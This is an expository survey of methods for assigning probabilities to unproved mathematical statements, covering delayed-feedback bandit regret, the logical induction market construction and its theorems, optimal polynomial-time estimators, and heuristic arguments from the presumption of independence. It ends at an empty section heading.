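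A few answers that never arrive add little regret. Masoudian, Zimmert and Seldin (2022), in *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Bandits with Delayed Feedback*, study learners that see only the loss of the option they chose. An earlier technique lets such a learner skip the questions with the longest delays, which adds about one unit of regret for each. Suppose that 1% of a million answers never arrive. Waiting for them adds about 5 × 10⁹ to D, and so about 70,000 to the regret if other delays are small, while skipping them adds about 10,000. Masoudian and colleagues prove that no method can do better in general, apart from constant factors. For mathematics, this suggests that scattered independent statements are a smaller problem than the ever-longer wait for decidable ones, because when nearly all answers are outstanding, skipping them adds about one unit of regret for every question on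 the list.

Delay adds less regret for some kinds of loss. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) explains that with random outcomes, the extra regret depends on the largest number of answers outstanding at once and not on T. For sufficiently curved losses, such as the squared loss, *Exploiting Curvature in Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* (2025) bounds the extra regret, up to constants, by the smaller of √D and the largest number of outstanding answers times ln T. With a delay of 99 over a million questions, this lowers the bound from about 10,000 to about 1,400. But when computation time doubles from one question to the next, the number of outstanding answers grows almost as fast as T, so neither result helps.

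Bistritz, Zhou and colleagues (2021) also weight the predictions in *No Weighted-Regret Learning in Adversarial Bandits with Delays*. They note that delays of the order of t log t give every algorithm regret proportional to T, but prove that with suitable weights, the weighted average regret of standard algorithms still tends to zero. They use this to find equilibria in games that players can only simulate. This range of delays includes those of the repeated coins, which grow in proportion to t, but not exponential delays.

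Work from 2026 has mostly refined the analysis. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) divides regret into the part that would exist without delay and a part that depends on how far the predictions move while answers are outstanding. A learner can therefore treat delay as a penalty for changing its predictions. *Optimal Learning in Games with Arbitrary Delays* (November 2026) applies a similar decomposition, grouped by when each answer arrives, to players who learn against one another.

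A reasoner with limited time may have to keep a computation running for every answer it is waiting for. *Capacity-Constrained Online Learning with Delays* (2025) studies how many outstanding answers a learner needs to follow at once. If the learner sees how every rival did and knows each delay in advance, following on the order of log T answers is enough to match the usual regret bound, up to logarithmic factors. If it doesn't know the delays, it must be able to abandon an answer it is following and must know the maximum delay. A reasoner can abandon a proof search at any time, but it can't know the maximum delay, because mathematics has none.

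## Logical induction: prices that no fast trader can exploit

A method that learns only from settled answers can learn little when nearly every answer is unsettled. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues also use the relations between unsettled statements. If a program gives a statement and its negation a probability of 0.4 each, we know without waiting for a proof that at least one of these probabilities is too low. *Logical Induction* treats probabilities as prices and requires that no fast trading strategy can make unlimited money from such mistakes.

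### The market

A share in a statement φ pays 1 dollar if φ is true and nothing otherwise. Each day n, a program publishes a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 for every statement, and it must buy or sell any number of shares at that price. A price of 0.3 means the program gives φ a probability of 30% that day. A slow theorem prover also publishes a growing finite list of theorems, Dₙ. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

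A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy for each day n in time polynomial in n. The strategy is a formula for the number of shares to buy or sell, and this number must depend continuously on the prices up to and including day n.

To value shares in unsettled statements, Garrabrant and colleagues consider every way of marking all statements true or false that agrees with Dₙ and with the logic of "and", "or" and "not". They call these worlds plausible on day n. The definition then has two parts:

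- A trader exploits the prices if its net worth, taken over all days n and all worlds plausible on day n, has a lower bound but no upper bound.
- A computable series of price lists satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to the theorem prover, if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. Such a series is a logical inductor.

The older betting argument for the rules of probability requires the bettor to be logically omniscient, because the opponent may know theorems that the bettor does not. The new criterion limits the opponents to fast programs.

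### One exploit

Suppose that φ and "not φ" each cost 40 cents every day. Each day, a trader buys one share of both for a total of 80 cents. Exactly one of them is true in every plausible world, so the pair is worth 1 dollar and the trader gains 20 cents. After 100 days it has gained 20 dollars without ever risking a loss. The strategy doesn't depend on which statement is true, and it works even if φ is independent and neither share ever pays out.

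The trader has to be more careful if the relation between two statements takes time to prove. Suppose that exactly one of φₙ and ψₙ is true for each n, but the proof arrives long after day n. Until then, both are false in some plausible worlds, where the pair is worth nothing. A trader that bought a new pair every day could build up unlimited losses in such worlds, so it would not count as exploiting the prices. The careful trader holds at most one unsettled pair at a time, so it never risks more than 80 cents at once, and it still gains 20 cents infinitely often.

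The criterion allows mistakes whose total cost is finite. If φ and "not φ" cost 0.4 each for a million days and then get correct prices, the first trader makes 200,000 dollars and gains nothing more after that.

### Why the strategies must be continuous

One can write a statement χ that is true exactly if its own price on day n is below 0.5. A trader allowed to make sudden jumps could profit at any price by buying χ at every price below 0.5 and selling it at every other price. A continuous strategy that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between, and the market can set that price.

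### Building a logical inductor

The construction first finds prices that defeat one trader, and then combines all traders into one.

**Prices for one trader.** A trader's strategy for day n determines how many shares of each statement it orders at any given list of prices. Adding each order to the statement's price and limiting the result to between 0 and 1 gives a new list of prices, which depends continuously on the old one. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, this operation leaves some list unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys a statement only if it costs 1 and sells it only if it costs 0, so it cannot gain in any world.

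For example, suppose one trader orders 0.7 − p shares of a statement at price p, another orders 0.4 − p, and we weight their orders by 1/2 and 1/4.

| Price p | First trader's weighted order | Second trader's weighted order | Total | New price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.100 | −0.025 | 0.075 | 0.575 |
| 0.6 | 0.050 | −0.050 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 0 | −0.075 | −0.075 | 0.625 |

The market sets the price at 0.6, the weighted average of 0.7 and 0.4. In this simple case the market works like a mixture of forecasters. Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer used continuity in a similar way in 2005, under the name defensive forecasting.

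Brouwer's theorem doesn't show how to compute the prices, so the program tries lists of rational prices until it finds one that limits the trader's gain on day n to 2⁻ⁿ dollars in every world. Over all days, the trader gains less than 1 dollar.

**Budgets.** Unlimited losses by one trader in the combination could cancel out another trader's gains, so the construction gives each trader a budget of b dollars and scales down any trade that could lose more than what is left. For example, if a trader with a budget of 5 dollars has lost 3 in some plausible world, it may make only a quarter of a trade that could lose 8 more there. A trader that never comes close to losing b dollars is unaffected.

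**All traders together.** A program can list all polynomial-time traders by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit. No program can work out how large a budget each trader needs, so the combination includes every trader k with every budget b = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and multiplies trader k's trades under budget b by 2^(−k−b). Trader k starts on day k, so only finitely many traders take part on any day. The combination can lose at most 2 dollars, the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over all k and b.

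The inductor publishes prices at which this combination gains less than 1 dollar. If trader k exploited these prices, it would also do so with some finite budget b. The combination would receive 2^(−k−b) of that trader's unlimited gains and lose at most 2 dollars on the other traders, so its own gains would also be unlimited. This contradicts the 1-dollar limit, so no polynomial-time trader exploits the prices.

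The argument also gives a number. Trader k with budget b can never gain more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars.

### Patterns that prices learn before the proofs arrive

Every price converges. If the price of φ fell below 0.3 and rose above 0.5 infinitely often, a trader could buy a share each time it was low and sell it each time it was high, gaining at least 20 cents per round. The limits, written P∞(φ), are also coherent, because similar traders could exploit the prices if they were not.

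For decidable statements, getting the right price in the limit is easy, because any program can wait for the proofs. The more useful theorems concern Pₙ(φₙ), the price on day n of the nth statement in a list, where a program can write down the nth statement in time polynomial in n. If every statement on the list is a theorem, this price tends to 1, however long the proofs take. A trader can buy one share whenever the current statement costs less than 0.9, wait for the proof, and repeat. If prices kept falling below 0.9, the trader would gain at least 10 cents infinitely many times.

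Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a slow program that outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although the axioms do not prove this in general. Running the program to completion on a single input proves it for that input. Long before the run ends, a logical inductor comes to assign high probability to the output being 0, 1 or 2. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could learn to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

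The prices also come to reflect relations between statements. If exactly three of the seven statements in each group are true, the group's seven prices add up to nearly 3 once n is large, even when nobody can tell which three are true. The theorem covers every linear inequality that holds between truth values, provided a fast program can list the inequalities. It also implies inductive coherence.

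### Correct frequencies

Logical inductors also learn frequencies, which inductive coherence does not guarantee. Suppose all statements on a quickly written list are decidable. A checking rule runs in polynomial time and gives statement i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to infinity. The weights may depend on the market prices, but only continuously. The list is pseudorandom with frequency p if the weighted share of true statements tends to p under every such rule. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for such a list, Pₙ(φₙ) tends to p.

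If the prices repeatedly fell below p by some fixed amount, a trader could buy at those times, holding at most one share in total of unsettled statements at any time. Its purchases define a checking rule, so a fraction p of its shares pay out in the long run. It paid less than p for each share, so its gains grow without limit.

The assumption differs slightly from the one behind the Benford test. The first digits of 3↑ⁿ3 must look random even to a fast program with access to the inductor's prices, because the rules may use those prices, which take far more than polynomial time to compute.

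### Calibration when answers are late

Let xᵢ be 1 if statement i is true and 0 otherwise. For decidable statements and any checking rule of the same kind, consider the average error

Σ wᵢ(Pᵢ(φᵢ) − xᵢ) / Σ wᵢ,

summed over the first n statements. If this average converges as n grows, it converges to 0. If it does not converge, it still comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often.

The second case happens with the repeated coins of the previous section, where each coin decides ten times as many statements as the one before. (A mathematical version uses distant digits of π instead of coins.) A price of 0.5 is right for every statement. But after the last statement decided by each coin, more than 90% of the statements so far have the same truth value, so the average error is more than 0.4 in one direction or the other. No fast program can predict these swings, and the criterion does not require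 the prices to follow them.

Two further theorems cover delays:

- The average error tends to 0 if the rule selects statements so far apart that a program can compute each answer before the next selected statement comes up. If statement n takes 2ⁿ steps to settle, the rule could select statements 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and so on. Only four of the first 65,536 statements then count.
- Suppose that a list looks random with frequency p to all rules that put only a bounded total weight on the statements within one waiting period. Then Pₙ(φₙ) still tends to p. For the repeated coins this gives 0.5, the forecast that an exponentially weighted average misses.

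EvOp, the minimax method for delayed answers, also gives the coins the right probability, but it needs an optimal forecaster in its pool. A logical inductor doesn't need one, because it is enough that no patient trader can profit from its prices differing from 0.5.

The diagonal argument still applies to logical inductors. Let statement n be true exactly if its own price on day n is below 0.5. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that these prices tend to 0.5. Every forecast is on the wrong side of 0.5, as the diagonal argument requires, and a test that could separate 0.4999999 from 0.5 would detect this. A continuous strategy cannot make that distinction sharply. Weak calibration avoids the argument in much the same way, by using overlapping classes. Neither continuous strategies nor overlapping classes make the forecasts more accurate.

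### Prices of independent statements

If the axioms neither prove nor refute φ, its limiting price lies strictly between 0 and 1. If the price fell toward 0, a trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25, another for at most 12.5, and so on, spending at most 1 dollar in total. Since φ is never refuted, it stays true in some plausible world, where the total value of the trader's shares grows without limit. A seller can exploit a price that rises toward 1 in the same way. These are gains on paper, since no share in φ will ever pay out.

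Description length limits how extreme the price can become. Let K(φ) be the number of bits in the shortest program that prints φ. There is a constant C > 0, which depends on the inductor but not on φ, such that every independent φ satisfies

C × 2^(−K(φ)) ≤ P∞(φ) ≤ 1 − C × 2^(−K(φ)).

For a statement with a 100-bit description, the lower limit is about C × 8 × 10⁻³¹. This excludes only a very small range of prices, so the theorem does not determine the price.

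Con, the statement that no contradiction follows from the axioms of Peano arithmetic, shows the difference between the two senses of "unprovable". For each n, consider the statement that no proof of up to 3↑ⁿ3 symbols leads to a contradiction. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it proves all of these statements, although checking them directly would take far too long. The price of the nth statement on day n therefore tends to 1. The price of Con itself converges to a number below 1, because the axioms neither prove nor disprove it. Similarly, suppose a program never stops but the axioms cannot prove this. The price of "it stops" converges to a positive number, while the price on day n of "it stops within 3↑ⁿ3 steps" tends to 0.

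This openness extends to infinite sets of axioms. If a program can print an infinite list of statements that are jointly consistent with the axioms, the limiting price of "the first n are all true" stays above the same positive number for every n. If the inductor treated each statement as a separate toss of a fair coin, that price would fall toward 0 as n grows.

We can therefore condition a logical inductor on a new axiom ψ by dividing the price of "φ and ψ" by the price of ψ. The result is a logical inductor for the enlarged set of axioms. Early prices can make this ratio greater than 1, which is impossible for a probability. For example, if the price of "φ and ψ" is 0.12 and the price of ψ is 0.01, the ratio is 12. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore cap it at 1.

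### Comparison with the universal prior

The limiting prices also provide a way to predict ordinary sequences. Add new symbols b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on to the language, each standing for a statement that the axioms leave completely open. For a record x of n bits, let P∞(x) be the limiting price of the statement that b₁ to bₙ have exactly the truth values in x. Then, with another constant C > 0,

P∞(x) ≥ C × M(x) for every record x,

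where M is Solomonoff's universal prior. The limit's total logarithmic loss is at most log₂(1/C) bits greater than M's on every record. Like M's forecasts, the limiting prices are only limit-computable, and the inequality does not apply to the prices on any particular day.

No such inequality holds in the other direction. Consider the infinite sequences in which bit k is 0 if program k stops with output 0, and 1 if it stops with output 1. If program k does neither, bit k can be either value. No program computes any of these sequences. M gives the set of them probability 0, because M can be approximated from below, and if the probability were positive, a program could compute one of the sequences by a kind of majority vote. But the limiting prices give the set a positive probability, because a program can list the requirements on the bits one by one, and the requirements are jointly consistent.

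This difference also weakens the retracted proposal to update the universal prior on the theorems of Peano arithmetic. M's probability that the first n axioms all hold falls to 0 as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues warn that the conditional probabilities may then not be well-behaved.

### The two questions from the Benford paper

The 2015 paper on the Benford test asked whether a program could both pass the generalized test and converge on every statement, and whether the limits could be coherent. A logical inductor gives a program of the required form if we let M(N) be the price of sentence N on day N.

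The list ψ, "not not ψ", "not not not not ψ" and so on then causes no trouble, because every member always has the same truth value as ψ. A fast program can list the differences in truth value, which are all 0, so the differences in price tend to 0. The prices along the list therefore tend to P∞(ψ), even when ψ is independent, and these limits are coherent.

The forecasts also converge to the right frequency on pseudorandom lists whose members a polynomial-time program can recognize. So the answer to both questions is essentially yes, with two changes. The list must look random even to rules that use the prices, and the traders are limited to polynomial time, whereas the Benford paper allowed much larger limits. The second change is minor, because the construction works with other time limits for traders. The inductor needs much more time than its traders, while the minimax algorithm for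 the Benford test needed not much more than its time limit.

### Running time

Searching for prices is slow enough by itself to make the published algorithm useless in practice. Ten statements priced to the nearest hundredth have 101¹⁰, or about 10²⁰, possible price lists. The program also needs increasingly precise prices, because the permitted gain halves every day. Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal" but give no formula for it. It depends on the order in which the program lists traders and prices.

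"Logical Induction" replies that Solomonoff's method inspired practical ways of combining many predictors even though it is not computable. The paper suggests trying a small set of very fast traders in a limited field, with approximate prices. This is a reasonable defense of the theory, but if the prices are only guaranteed to withstand a few simple traders, the guarantees cover only the patterns those traders can use.

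### Speed of learning

No program can compute, for every theorem and every ε > 0, a day after which the theorem's price stays above 1 − ε. Given such a program, we could decide whether any sentence φ is a theorem, which no program can do for every φ. We would search for a proof of φ and, at the same time, search for an ε and a day after the computed one on which the price of φ is at most 1 − ε. If φ is not a theorem, its limiting price is below 1, so the second search succeeds.

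That result covers all theorems at once, but even a single simple list of statements can have no computable deadline if the proofs are slow. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … be refutable statements, with φₙ refuted only after day n. The price of φₙ on day n tends to 0. Suppose a program could compute, for each j, a day after which these prices stay below 4⁻ʲ. A trader could wait until it had computed that day and the day had passed, then buy 2ʲ shares of the current statement for at most 2⁻ʲ dollars. It would spend at most 1 dollar over all j, yet on the day of each purchase the shares would be worth 2ʲ dollars in some plausible world. The trader would therefore exploit the prices, so no such program exists.

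Even correct prices can fail the criterion if the market reaches them too soon. If the market priced every one of these statements at 0 from the start, a trader could take n shares of φₙ for free, and the plausible worth of its holdings would have no upper limit. The criterion therefore measures caution relative to what the theorem prover has shown so far, rather than accuracy.

The bound of 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars limits the number of mistakes. Trader 20 with a budget of 1 dollar can gain at most about 6.3 million dollars. If it gains 10 cents whenever it buys an underpriced theorem, it can do so at most about 63 million times, but the bound doesn't limit how far apart those times are.

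### Early prices and the order of the traders

Changing the prices on finitely many days does not affect whether the criterion holds. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that one could set every price to 0 on day 23 and still have a logical inductor. The theorems therefore guarantee nothing about the price of one statement on one day. For example, a logical inductor can assign a price of 97% to "the first digit of 3↑↑↑3 is 1" on any given day before the statement is settled.

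The construction bases its prices on the orders of many traders, and traders that keep losing run out of money, so the prices are not arbitrary. But nobody has shown how good they are on any particular day.

The order of the traders is also a free choice. If the list runs through programs by length, a 100-bit program comes at about place 2¹⁰⁰ and starts trading on about day 10³⁰, with a weight of about 2^(−2^100). Another order could put this program earlier, and the criterion does not favor either order. The order affects only how soon the price of a decidable statement becomes right, but it can affect the final price of an independent statement, since no proof ever settles the bets on it. Two logical inductors for Peano arithmetic may therefore disagree about Con forever. The choice of a universal machine raises much the same problem.

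### What the criterion leaves out

Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from such a method and prove versions of the first twelve. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, stress that they designed logical inductors to have only two of these, computability and resistance to exploitation, and that the other ten follow. The best argument for the criterion is that so many other properties follow from it. They also concede that the way the algorithm updates its probabilities is not very transparent, and that a more principled account may exist.

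One missing property is certainty about a generalization once all its instances check out. No computable method with coherent limits can have it. Others are missing for less fundamental reasons. We cannot direct the inductor to work on one conjecture, and it has no method for choosing which calculations are worth making. There is also no guarantee for questions like "what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false?", because the condition has a limiting price of 0. Garrabrant and colleagues claim only partial progress on Clark Glymour's puzzle about old evidence, which Garber took up in 1983. The prices come to reflect new patterns in old facts, but the algorithm finds these patterns by trying every polynomial-time trader.

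Levine's survey for mathematicians, *Math for AI Safety* (2026), presents logical induction as one answer to a problem about programs that can read each other's code. One program may have to decide whether to cooperate before it can prove what the other will do, and the price of "the other program cooperates" would give it a degree of confidence. The theorems support this use for a long series of similar encounters, where a persistent error would give some trader an unlimited profit, but not for a single encounter.

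## The probability of a single conjecture

A mathematician deciding whether to work on a conjecture needs a probability for that one statement. The guarantees for logical inductors, like most earlier ones, concern infinite lists of statements, so they allow any probability from 0 to 1 for a particular conjecture today.

Scoring programs on that one statement does not help either. One program always outputs 1 and another always outputs 0. Both are very short and finish at once, and if the statement is true or false at all, one of them is exactly right. In *What's the probability of the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2017), the mathematician Andrew MacFie applied this argument to the Riemann hypothesis, which was then open. If it is the only question, the best approximation to the answer is the answer itself, which a program can print with almost no computation. If it is one of infinitely many questions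 and only the long run counts, the forecast for it makes no difference. We now know that "always output 1" was the better program, but this could not help anyone choose between the two in 2017.

MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, concludes that we can judge a program's probabilities only over a whole set of questions. Judging the program by its worst result is too crude. A program that always answers 1/2 has a squared loss of 0.25 on every question. Any program with a smaller worst loss must be on the correct side of 1/2 every time, so rounding its answers would solve every question. A program that can't do that minimizes its worst loss by always answering 1/2. MacFie therefore prefers to average the loss over a distribution of questions, but sees no objective way to choose which set a particular conjecture belongs to.

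This matters for a proposal by the mathematician Doron Zeilberger, who in 1993 imagined a paper from about 2100 whose abstract gives Goldbach's conjecture a probability above 0.99999. Two authors who used different sets of questions could publish different probabilities for the same conjecture. MacFie also notes that uncertainty accumulates when later work builds on such results. If an argument needs 100 independent results, each with probability 99%, the chance that all of them are right is 37%.

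### Optimal estimates for a distribution of questions

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy and Appel, 2016) begins with a bet on whether 7614829, the license plate number of a passing car, is prime. A friend who is only guessing offers 10 to 1 odds that it is composite. You can check in your head that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide it, which puts the probability that it is prime at about 24%. (Kosoy and Appel get 22% because they round 1/ln N to 0.06.) The bet is worth taking whenever this probability is above 1/11, so you accept, but you lose because the number is 271 × 28,099.

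To say what makes such an estimate good, they choose a probability distribution over questions for each size k. Let f(x) be 1 if the answer to question x is yes and 0 if it is no. A polynomial-time program P is an optimal polynomial-time estimator if every polynomial-time program Q satisfies

E[(P(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − f(x))²] + ε(k),

where E is the average over questions of size k and ε is negligible, meaning that it eventually falls below 1/k, 1/k² and every other power of this kind. No efficient rival can then have a noticeably smaller average squared loss. (The general theory also allows other standards for ε.)

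Most of the useful properties follow from the fact that P's errors cannot correlate with anything a fast program can compute. Suppose that a fast program S has outputs between −1 and 1, and let c be the average of (P − f) × S. The rival P − cS then has an average squared loss of

E[(P − f)²] − 2c² + c² × E[S²] ≤ E[(P − f)²] − c².

Since no rival may gain more than ε, c can be at most √ε in size. The rival needs a rough value of c for each k, so this theorem lets programs store a short "advice" text for each size. Different choices of S give different properties:

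- **Calibration.** Let S be 1 when P is between 0.3 and 0.4, and 0 otherwise. The average forecast on those questions must then be close to the share with the answer yes, unless such questions are very rare.
- **Addition.** If P₁ and P₂ are optimal for two incompatible properties, neither one's errors correlate with S, so the errors of P₁ + P₂ do not either. The sum is therefore a good estimate for "one or the other".
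- **Uniqueness.** If P₁ and P₂ are both optimal for the same questions, let S be P₁ − P₂. The averages of (P₁ − f) × S and (P₂ − f) × S are both close to 0, and so is their difference, which is the average of (P₁ − P₂)².

Kosoy and Appel also prove versions of the rules for conditional probabilities and for multiplying the probabilities of independent events. "Independent" here means roughly that the answer to one question gives a fast program no usable information about the other.

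Such estimators don't always exist. They do exist under a weaker standard for ε if, for example, a fast program can generate random questions together with their answers. The estimator then tries all programs up to a length of order log k on a sample of solved questions and uses the one with the smallest loss. With enough advice, an estimator exists for every distribution, but it may be impossible to compute the advice.

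The license plate is a slightly misleading example, because mathematicians have known a polynomial-time test for primality since 2002. An optimal polynomial-time estimator would therefore give this number a probability of about 0 of being prime. The 24% figure suits someone watching a car go by, who can do much less computation. Questions built from one-way functions fit the definition better, since for some of them always answering 1/2 is optimal.

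MacFie's problem arises again if there is only one question of each size. At each size, either "always yes" or "always no" then has no loss. An optimal estimator cannot be noticeably worse than either, so it must be almost exactly right at every large size. The statements "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is 1" are an example, with one statement for each n. If no polynomial-time program can compute the answers, this list has no optimal estimator without advice. With one bit of advice for each n, the optimal estimator prints a stored answer. The 30% forecast that the Benford test requires is not optimal in either case.

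Kosoy and Appel do not claim that their theory covers famous conjectures. A bet on a license plate can be settled with a known amount of computation, but a bet on "there are no odd perfect numbers" might never be settled, because an odd perfect number could exist but be too large to find, or there could be none and no proof of that. Kosoy and Appel are even more doubtful about probabilities for the continuum hypothesis, which is independent of ZFC.

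### Two reference classes for one number

The estimated probability that 7614829 is prime depends on which other numbers we compare it with. Its last digit is 9, so it belongs to the class of numbers not divisible by 2 or 5. Its digits add up to 37, so it also belongs to the class of numbers not divisible by 3. Both classes are natural choices, but they give different probabilities.

| Numbers of about this size | Share that are prime |
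|---|---|
| All | 6.3% |
| Last digit is 1, 3, 7 or 9 | 15.8% |
| Sum of digits is not a multiple of 3 | 9.5% |
| Both of the last two conditions | 23.7% |
| Multiples of 271 | 0% |

Each figure is calibrated for its own class. Here we can combine the two observations, because we know how often they occur together and how each affects the chance of being prime. But there is no obvious place to stop adding conditions, and in a class that contains only this number, the frequency of primes is exactly 0.

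We often can't combine the classes a conjecture belongs to. In 2017 one could have counted the Riemann hypothesis among statements about primes that had passed every numerical test, or among conjectures that most specialists believed. The first class includes famous failures, such as the belief that a standard formula always overestimates the number of primes, which John Littlewood refuted in 1914. Nobody knew the frequency of true statements in either class, let alone in their overlap. The minimax method for the Benford test chooses between classes by description length and past frequencies, but it needs many settled cases to choose reliably.

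### Estimates from the structure of a statement

A heuristic argument estimates a probability from the way a statement is built, without counting similar statements. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, study arguments with one uncertain ingredient, which they call the presumption of independence. If we have probabilities for A and B but know nothing about how they are related, we provisionally set

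P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B),

and we revise this if we later notice a connection. For quantities, the rule is E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y]. The mathematician Terence Tao had described the rule in 2012, and number theorists had long used it informally.

The rule is enough to derive the chance that a large number N is prime, which the earlier examples took for granted:

1. N is prime if no smaller prime divides it. A prime p divides a random number with probability 1/p.
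2. If we presume that these events are independent, the share of primes near x is q(x) = (1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/3)(1 − 1/5) …, with one factor for each prime below x.
3. If we move from x to x + h, we pass about q(x) × h more primes, and each multiplies the product by about 1 − 1/x. So q(x) falls at the rate q(x)²/x, which means that 1/q(x) grows at the rate 1/x.
4. The natural logarithm also grows at the rate 1/x. Hence 1/q(x) is ln x plus a constant, and q(x) is close to 1/ln x for large x.

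Learning that N is odd removes the factor 1 − 1/2, which doubles the probability to 2/ln N. Removing the factors for 3 and 5 as well gives the 23.7% for the license plate.

The prime number theorem confirms 1/ln x, but the derivation is less reliable than it looks. Franz Mertens proved in 1874 that the product over the actual primes below x is close to 0.56/ln x. If we use only the primes up to √x, which are enough to test whether x is prime, we get about 1.12/ln x. This discrepancy doesn't show up in the derivation because step 3 requires the answer to be self-consistent.

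Christiano and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the twin prime conjecture, which was open when they wrote. It states that infinitely many primes x have another prime at x + 2. If x being prime and x + 2 being prime are independent events, each x has a chance of about 1/ln² x of starting such a pair. Adding these chances for all x up to a million gives about 6,250 expected pairs.

But the events are related. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. If divisibility by 3 were independent for the two numbers, the chance that neither is divisible by 3 would be 4/9. The correct chance is 1/3, so we must multiply the estimate by 3/4. Together, the corrections for all the primes multiply the estimate by about 1.32, giving 8,248 pairs, compared with the actual number of 8,169. The expected number of pairs grows without limit, so if we also treat different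 pairs as independent, the conjecture has probability 1.

Other statements get intermediate values. SHA-256 is a widely used function that turns any text into 256 bits that look random. Consider the statement that it outputs only zeros for some 256-bit string. This is decidable, but trying all 2²⁵⁶ strings is infeasible. If each string independently has a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of working, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. This probability is for one particular statement and does not depend on a record of similar cases, unlike a forecast of 30% for a list of first digits.

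We can also use the rule to answer a question that MacFie quotes. Kurt Gödel suggested that we can estimate the probability that, for every n, at least one digit between the nth and the n²th decimal digits of π is not 0. He thought this probability would approach 1 as we check more values of n. The logician George Boolos asked how many values we would need to check before it exceeded 0.999. If we treat the unchecked digits as independent and all ten values as equally likely, checking n = 2 is enough. The digit between the second and the fourth is 1. The next case fails only if five particular digits are all 0, which has a chance of 1 in 100,000, and later cases add almost nothing to that risk.

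### Where the presumption fails

Such an argument can assign probability 1 to a false statement. For example, the same reasoning gives probability 1 that there are infinitely many pairs of primes x and x + 1. But one of any two neighboring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Christiano and colleagues therefore distinguish two sources of error. The stated probability accounts for chance, such as an unusual run of primes, but not for the risk that someone will notice a connection that overturns the calculation.

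Fermat's Last Theorem shows both. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is above 2. Take b to be at most a. For a given a, there are a sums of the form aⁿ + bⁿ, all between aⁿ and 2aⁿ, and about (2^(1/n) − 1) × a nth powers in the same range. If the two sets are unrelated, the expected number of matches is about

(2^(1/n) − 1) / aⁿ⁻².

Adding this up over all a gives an infinite total for n = 2 and n = 3 and a finite one for larger n. Christiano and colleagues calculate these probabilities of a solution:

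| n | Probability of a solution | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | solutions exist |
| 3 | 100% | none |
| 4 | 2.8% | none |
| 5 | 0.14% | none |
| 6 or more, in total | 0.005% | none |

For n = 4, the estimate changes as more facts are taken into account. Ruling out a = 6 lowers it to 2.3%. Multiplying any solution through by 2, 3 and so on gives another solution, so only solutions without a common factor count as new. This lowers the estimate to 1.4%. Two further corrections for how the powers are spread raise it to 2.2%.

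For n = 3, the argument is wrong. It predicts about three solutions with numbers up to a million, and there are none. Chance alone would produce that result about 5% of the time, so the search is only weak evidence against the argument. A formula that turns any solution into a larger one explains why there are no solutions. Every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. Finding the formula was much easier than proving the whole theorem, but it still took mathematical work, and it changes the probability of a solution from 1 to 0.

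The heuristic does better on a similar equation. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions in positive integers. The presumption of independence instead predicts infinitely many solutions, spaced very far apart. Noam Elkies found one in 1988. The smallest solution has d = 422,481.

### Turning the presumption into a program

These calculations rely on someone's judgment about which connections matter. Christiano and colleagues would like a program, called a heuristic estimator, to take a quantity and a set of arguments and output a best guess. They list six requirements for its estimates, which should equal the true value for constants, add up correctly, agree with proofs, not change when irrelevant arguments are added, not depend on the order or repetition of arguments, and presume independence where no argument suggests a connection. In 2022 they knew of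 no estimator that met all six.

The difficulty appears even in tiny logical circuits. One example circuit has three random input bits and outputs 1 for two of the eight possible inputs, so the probability that it outputs 1 is 25%. Treating the inputs to every gate as independent gives 30/64, or about 47%, which is wrong because two of the gates share an input. Another estimator keeps track of chosen correlations, but it sometimes outputs "probabilities" below 0 or above 1.

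Even an ideal estimator could be manipulated. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1 and we know nothing else, so the best guess for their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the guess to 1. If B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, so the correct proof has made the estimate worse. Someone who chooses which proofs to show can do this on purpose, like the opponent who manipulates a reasoner by proving selected theorems.

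Logical inductors solve a different problem. Christiano and colleagues point out that an inductor would not raise the probability it assigns to the twin prime conjecture in response to the argument above. It could start to rely on such arguments only after many of them had led to accurate predictions.

In 2025 Neyman proposed a narrower conjecture about when surprising facts have explanations. Take a random reversible circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each has about a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving an output that also ends in n zeros. We would expect about 2ⁿ such cases, so a circuit with none would be an extraordinary coincidence. Neyman conjectured that a single fast program can check a short explanation for every circuit with none, but accepts no text as an explanation for 99% of random circuits. The conjecture is meant to make precise the idea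 that such a large departure from independence always has a reason that someone could point out.

### Recorded forecasts and what happened

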